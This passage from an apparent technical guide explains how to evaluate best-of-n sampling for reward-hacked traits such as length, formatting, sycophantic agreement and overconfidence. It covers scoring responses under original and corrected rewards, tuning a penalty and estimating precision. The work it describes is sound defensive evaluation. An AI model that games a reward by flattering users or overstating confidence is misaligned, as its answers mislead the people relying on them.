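A developer can check for these problems before deployment with one set of scored responses. For example, they could draw 256 responses to each of 200 representative prompts, score them with the original and corrected rewards, and label every response for length, formatting, agreement and confidence. The pool estimator then gives each trait's average at every n up to 256 under both rewards. Plotting n on a logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same width, making it easier to see whether a trait is still rising or has started to rise again.

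The labels should come from a different detector than the one in the penalty, and people should check some of the responses selected at the largest n. A separate judge should also rate quality, so that the plot shows how much the correction lowers it. Because opposite changes can cancel out in an average, the developer should plot agreement separately for prompts where the user is right and where the user is wrong.

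The developer can use the same responses to tune the penalty. Changing c only changes how the responses are ranked, so the developer can try many values without generating more text, then choose one that keeps the trait near its original level over the range of n they plan to use. They should check that value on new prompts, because a value tuned on 200 prompts may fit peculiarities of those prompts.

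Estimates are less precise at the largest values of n. With 256 responses per prompt, the estimate at n = 64 is about as precise as one from seven equally weighted responses. Over 200 prompts, that is equivalent to about 1,400 responses, so a trait with a 20% share would have a standard error of roughly one percentage point, plus any error from the choice of prompts. At n = 256, only one response per prompt counts. If a trait is still rising at the largest n with a usable estimate, the developer should choose a smaller n or draw more responses, because the trait could keep rising in larger pools.
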